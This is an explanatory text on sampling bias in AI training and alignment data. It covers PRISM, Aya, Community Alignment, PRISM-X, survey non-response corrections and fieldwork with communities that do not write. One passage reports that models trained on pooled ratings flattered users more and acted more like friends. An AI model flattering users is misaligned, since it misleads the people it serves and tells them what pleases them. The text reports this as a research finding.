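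A model's predictions about a group can still be useful, since it may have been trained on interviews, court records and careful studies by outsiders. Recent models usually predict correctly how the views of European groups differ from the national average. But without real answers from the group, nobody can tell a good prediction from a stereotype.

Real answers break the circle because they come from outside the model. They can serve as examples in the prompt. In Holtdirk and colleagues' test with answers missing according to ideology, ten real respondents raised gpt-oss-120b's coverage from 65% to 84%, and 100 raised it to 88%. They can also measure the model's error directly, as in a method called prediction-powered inference:

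corrected estimate = average prediction for the whole group + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people surveyed

Suppose the model predicts 45% support across B. In a survey of 100 randomly chosen members, support was 20%, but the model predicted 45% for those same people. Subtracting this 25-point difference from the prediction for all of B gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

The model adds information here only if it can predict which members of B are more likely to endorse the norm. If it assigns everyone in B the same 45% probability, the corrected estimate is just the survey's result, with a margin of error of about eight points, because all the information comes from the 100 people surveyed.

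How those people came to answer also matters. Holtdirk and colleagues note that such corrections usually need a representative set of real answers, and can stay biased when a person's answer affects whether it is missing. If the 100 members of B are volunteers from its few online writers, 60% of them may endorse the norm. The formula would then move the estimate from 45% to 60%, further from the truth.

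## Collecting data from missing communities

New answers help only if they come from the right people. In the last example, a hundred volunteers came from the few members of community B who write online, and their answers moved the estimate of B's support for a norm further from the truth. Since 1946, survey researchers have had a remedy that depends more on how they choose people than on how many take part.

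### Following up people who didn't answer

In *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946), the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz dealt with postal questionnaires, which are cheap to send and easy to ignore. They proposed sending interviewers to a random sample of the people who hadn't replied, then combining the two groups:

estimate = f × (average among people who replied) + (1 − f) × (average among those interviewed)

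Here f is the share who replied. The people interviewed can stand for everyone who didn't reply because the researchers picked them at random.

The method works even in the harder version of the example, where 60% of B's writers endorse the norm but only 20% of B as a whole does. Writers make up 45.5% of the country, and 69.9% of them endorse the norm, compared with 60.9% of everyone else. If interviewers surveyed 400 randomly chosen non-writers, the estimate would on average be 0.455 × 69.9% + 0.545 × 60.9%, or 65%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The interviewers wouldn't need to know who belongs to B. Census weights left the estimate at 69%, and more text from the same kinds of writers wouldn't have improved it.

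Some of the 400 will also refuse to talk to an interviewer. If 30% refuse, the views of 16% of the country will still be unknown, down from 54.5%. If support among the refusers is 10 points lower than among those who answered, the estimate will be 1.6 points too high. That is much better than before, but these last refusals may be the most closely tied to people's views. For example, a woman may turn away an interviewer from a technology company for the same reason she keeps her writing offline.

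The method also needs a list of people to draw from, such as a postal survey's mailing list. A web corpus comes with no list of the people who didn't write, so researchers would have to start from households, as national surveys do. The household directories that many Amish settlements print could serve as a list, though some families might object to that use.

### From a survey to training data

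Interviewers could collect training data by visiting a random sample of people who are missing from the corpus. They could ask survey questions, record people explaining their views, and have them choose between a model's answers.

The recordings would be of little use in pretraining. If 400 people each spoke for an hour at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would come to 3.6 million words. Even repeated 20 times, they would make up less than one part in 100,000 of FineWeb. Post-training datasets are far smaller, so a few thousand examples can matter. The survey answers would also show how far a community's writers differ from its other members, which was an assumption in the previous section's sensitivity analysis.

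Nobody appears to have published a dataset collected from a random sample of people missing from a training corpus. Most data collection starts with people who are already online and willing to take part.

### Who took part in the main collections

Researchers have built three open datasets to bring more kinds of people into post-training. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. For *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), volunteers wrote and edited questions and answers in their own languages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset for which people chose the best of four answers.

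| Collection | People | Countries | Languages | How people joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 (by birth) | Almost all English | Crowdwork website, £9 an hour |
| Aya | 2,997 registered | 119 | 65 | Online volunteers |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | 5 | Data-labelling platform, $28 to $90 an hour |

PRISM recruited through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. It sampled 300 people each from Britain and the United States, roughly matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. In late 2023, only 10% of them said they were unfamiliar with language models, and all of them needed English and an internet connection to take part.

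People wrote their own prompts, so the choice of participants also affected which subjects came up. Participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. A dataset with too many Americans may therefore train a model on the subjects Americans argue about, as well as on their opinions.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how much it matters who gives the feedback. They let randomly drawn groups of participants pick their favourite model, then checked how well that choice suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others rated poorly, and groups made up only of men tended to choose worse for people who weren't men. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people chose worse for people who weren't white than representative groups of the same size did, but slightly better for the population as a whole, so a developer who checked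 only the average would have preferred the all-white groups.

Aya reached many more languages, but more than two-thirds of its registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68% were male. Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one user each. The sign-up process also kept people out at first because it required an account on the chat service Discord, which was unavailable or little used in some countries. The organisers then added Google accounts as an alternative. The site worked on phones, which 46% of users relied on, but contributors still had to be online and able to read and write.

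Most of what Aya collected was also knowledge rather than opinion. Its published examples include questions about the capital of Bahia and how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival. Sahu and colleagues found that cultural facts and general references, such as food and holidays, made up most of the cultural content in all the datasets they labelled. They also found that adding languages to a dataset brought in more places, but the share of cultural content soon stopped rising. Developers who want people's views on a subject such as marriage have to ask about it directly, whichever languages they collect.

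Even when a collection effort succeeds, the data may not be used to train a model. Wolof, a West African language, wasn't on the organisers' original list, but volunteers contributed enough of it for the dataset to include it. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the developers still had to leave Wolof out when they trained the accompanying model.

Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers working on African languages, gives speakers more say in the research. In a 2020 paper, its members described building translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, with contributions from people who had no formal training in the field. Much of the text the project used came from Jehovah's Witnesses' publications, because few other translations existed. The project therefore did more to broaden the range of people doing the research than the range of opinions in the data.

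### When no answer on offer fits

People can take part in data collection without being able to express their views, because in most preference datasets they choose between answers written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If every answer offered is secular, a participant who wants a religious reply can only choose the one she dislikes least.

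To find out how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples designed to be nationally representative. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, including answers written to reflect opposite values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave 21 models the same requests. The models' English answers leaned so consistently towards secular and self-expression values that they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

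Sampling several answers from the same model didn't help much. On average, a set of four answers included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. For survival values, it rose from 30% to 53%.

This affected what a model could learn. Using PRISM's prompts, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the answer in each set that best reflected a chosen value, then trained models on those choices. Models trained on PRISM's original answers beat their starting versions on that value only about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from a dataset but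 doesn't measure what people want.

Community Alignment uses these varied answers. It has 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity but, unlike the survey, isn't matched by education or region. Either a farm worker in rural Bihar or an office worker in Mumbai could count towards India's total, but the office worker is much more likely to have an account on a labelling platform.

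### Does training on the new data work?

Two years after PRISM, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of its participants to try models trained on their ratings. They compared four models without knowing which was which. A model trained on everyone's pooled ratings had 1.6 times the original Llama model's odds of being ranked first. A version that also learned each person's preferences did only slightly better.

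Much of this improvement had little to do with values. The trained models wrote longer answers, which people tended to prefer, and the pooled model's advantage shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for length. The trained models also flattered users more and acted more like friends. Collecting ratings from a wider range of people can therefore teach a model what most people enjoy in a conversation without teaching it what they believe.

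The follow-up also gives some evidence that old data can remain valid. When participants saw the instructions for AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But 970 of the original participants weren't in the second study, and they may have changed their minds more.

The same study tested whether simulated people could replace real ones. GPT-4o received each participant's profile and conversations, then guessed which model that person had ranked first. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Guesses based on each participant's own numerical ratings were right 69% of the time.

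A September 2026 study, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained models directly on existing answers to the World Values Survey, so it tests how a developer could use such answers, not how to collect them. The researchers tested models on one question, "How important is God in your life?", which people answer from 1 to 10. They told each model to answer as a person of a given country, sex, age and education level, and compared its answers with those of real people in that group.

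Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, matched the answers of five groups worst, all of them American. The researchers trained it on 1,180 examples showing those groups' most common answers to other questions, leaving out everything about religion. Training took under 15 minutes on one processor. The average distance between the model's answers and the groups' answers about God fell by 16.8%, from 0.34 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

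The gain held on a question the model hadn't trained on, but it didn't reliably extend to other Americans. Results improved for six of the 12 other American groups and got worse for the other six. They improved for 20 of 23 Slovak groups and got worse for 20 of 23 Chinese groups. The average answer is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China. The simplest explanation is that Bielik learned to give higher answers for every group, which helped wherever people are fairly religious. The paper likewise concludes that training moved the error from one population to another.

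The same method failed for Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. After training on 1,003 answers from Chinese groups, it moved further from four of the five groups it was supposed to match. The paper suggests that the model may be too small or its earlier post-training too strong, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

These results are a reason not to judge a data collection by how much it helps the people it came from. They are also about models imitating a named group, so they don't show whether survey answers can correct a model's default values.

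### Interviewing people who don't write

Online data collection excludes people who can't read, however well it pays. *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities* (Hirmer, Leonard and colleagues, 2021) draws on years of interviews, mostly in rural Africa, to explain how researchers can include them. Fieldwork brings more of these people into the data, but it also creates new ways for their views to get lost during the interview.

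Interviewers are one source of error. In a study in Nepal, people told male interviewers less about sex and contraception. A very religious interviewer may phrase questions in religious terms and mistake ordinary gratitude for piety. These errors are serious in research on values because they could make a whole village look more devout or conventional than it is.

People may also say what they think is expected of them, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. In a close-knit village, an unpopular opinion is hard to voice in front of neighbours. Among the Buganda and Busoga in Uganda, a male head of household customarily speaks for his wife and children when he is present. Hirmer and colleagues recommend interviewing people alone, in groups of men or women, and in mixed groups. Village leaders and close relatives may need separate sessions.

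Visitors who ask people what they value can influence the answers. If a team is known to build schools, people have good reason to say how much they value education. A poster headed "Energy" can lead people to talk about electricity. Similarly, an AI company that asked villagers what they wanted from AI might learn mostly what they hoped the company would bring.

Translation is another difficulty. Uganda has 41 languages, and only about 5% of its people speak English fluently. Even neighbouring peoples can use the same word differently. *Omunyoro* means "husband" among the Toro, but a member of the tribe among the Bunyoro. Hirmer and colleagues therefore advise hiring local interviewers and having them transcribe their own interviews. They also suggest noting tone and gesture, which a transcript leaves out.

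Translated interviews can still be useful for training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites an experiment by Jinnai on Japanese morality, in which English-language data reflecting Japanese norms worked better than Japanese-language data reflecting Western ones. An accurate English translation of a farmer's interview may therefore teach a model more about her values than a large amount of foreign text translated into her language.

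### Choosing whom to ask

When interviews are expensive, researchers want to ask the people whose answers would be most informative. A machine learning method called active learning automates this choice. After each round of answers, the system identifies where its predictions are least certain and requests more answers there.

This can go badly wrong when some people rarely answer. The system is uncertain about them because it has so few of their answers, so it keeps asking them and keeps getting nothing. Robinson and colleagues propose ranking requests by

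expected value = information in an answer × probability of getting an answer

For the probability, they use an optimistic estimate, so that the system doesn't give up too early on people whose response rate is uncertain.

They tested the correction on four artificial datasets in which requests succeeded 30% of the time overall but only once in a thousand tries in one region. When requests targeted the cases where several models disagreed most, the correction improved predictions on three datasets. It made them worse on the fourth, because the pattern among those who answered was misleading about the rest. On shopping data, the correction improved a standard measure of accuracy by up to 10%.

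The fourth dataset most closely resembles a community with unusual values. Suppose an answer from group B is worth four times as much as one from group A, but members of B answer 5% of requests and members of A answer 50%. The formula gives 0.2 for B and 0.5 for A, so the system asks A. It asks B only after the value of another answer from A has fallen by 60%. This is a sensible way to improve general accuracy on a fixed budget, but it is poorly suited to finding out what B thinks.

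A developer interested in B could instead try to raise the response rate, for instance by sending a local interviewer who speaks the language. At a response rate of 25%, B's score would rise to 1.0, twice A's. Robinson and colleagues also left out the case where people's failure to respond depends on something the data don't record, which is often the one that matters for values.

### When a few people stand for millions

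In Aya, one volunteer wrote or edited all the Zulu examples and another all the Sindhi examples, though both languages have millions of speakers. In 12 of the 65 languages, five or fewer people supplied all the examples. The median language had 15 contributors.

More examples from the same person add little, because one person's opinions tend to agree with each other. Survey statisticians use this approximation:

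effective number of examples = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of examples, m is the number from each person, and ρ is the correlation between two examples from the same person. The table shows how many independent examples 1,000 examples are equivalent to if ρ is 0.5.

| Contributors | Examples from each | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 20 | 50 | 39 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |

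A model can learn a community's values far better from 200 people who answer five questions each than from one enthusiast who answers many. The number of contributors matters less for factual questions, since one careful person can describe a festival correctly. But if a dataset mixes the two kinds of question, a model may learn one Zulu speaker's opinion of strict parents the same way it learns the date of a holiday.

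The formula also assumes that contributors are typical of their community, and people who volunteer for an AI project may not be. For example, an Amish man who signed up on the online platform Prolific would not represent his church well. Former members might be easier to recruit and have a lot to say, but they would probably disagree with current members on the most important questions.

### Cost, consent and control

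Paying online participants is cheap by the standards of AI development. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour for 70 minutes each, about £16,000 in total. Fieldwork costs more per person because interviewers have to travel, often on roads that are passable only in some seasons, and somebody has to transcribe and translate every recording.

Hirmer and colleagues note that a generous reward may persuade people to take part against their better judgement, or to say what they think the researcher wants to hear. In rural Uganda, even a gift of soap can be awkward, because politicians hand out soap to buy votes. Hirmer and colleagues recommend following local expectations, with advice from local organisations. Unpaid work, however, favours people with time to spare. Singh and colleagues list the cost of people's time as one possible reason why some regions contributed so little.

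Consent is harder to obtain from people who have never used a chatbot. A long form may confuse them, and signing a document can feel like a commitment to something else. Hirmer and colleagues recommend explaining the project aloud in familiar terms, recording spoken consent, and leaving the phone number of a local person who can withdraw someone's data. Researchers collecting data for AI training would also have to explain that withdrawal may come too late to change a finished model.

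Projects also differ in who controls the data. Anyone can use Aya's data for free, including for profit, which makes it more useful to small research groups but means that contributors can't choose who benefits. Te Hiku's guardianship licence lets the community choose. A developer could accept such terms and still learn from the data, for example by letting the community keep the recordings and run its own tests of the model. Researchers should at least report back, since people who give interviews and never hear about the results may refuse the next team.

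### What reweighting can't fix

Reweighting existing data can replace collecting new data if a community has enough writers and they are typical of its members. It costs less and requires no fieldwork.

In the harder version of the example, 60% of B's writers endorse the norm. Weights can then reach the true 65% only by giving B half the corpus (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 60% = 65%), even though B is a tenth of the country. On another question, where B's writers are typical and support is 70% in A and 20% in B, the same weights would give 45% instead of 65%. Interviews with B's non-writers supply the missing opinions directly, without overweighting B.

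New data is also the only remedy when the answers people could choose from never included the one a community's members would have chosen. The dataset then has no examples of that answer to give more weight to, just as a corpus has no text to give more weight to when a community is missing from it altogether.

Most collections then need their own weights. If researchers interview 200 people from A and 200 from B to learn about each group with similar precision, they have to count B's answers as 10% of the total when estimating the national average. They should keep B's answers at full weight when checking how well the model serves B. Weights can also correct for refusals if the people who refused are similar to those in the same village or age group who agreed to be interviewed.

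A model trained on a perfect sample can still be unbalanced, because post-training can make it overrepresent the majority's views. Developers should therefore keep some of the interviews out of training and use them to check the finished model's answers.
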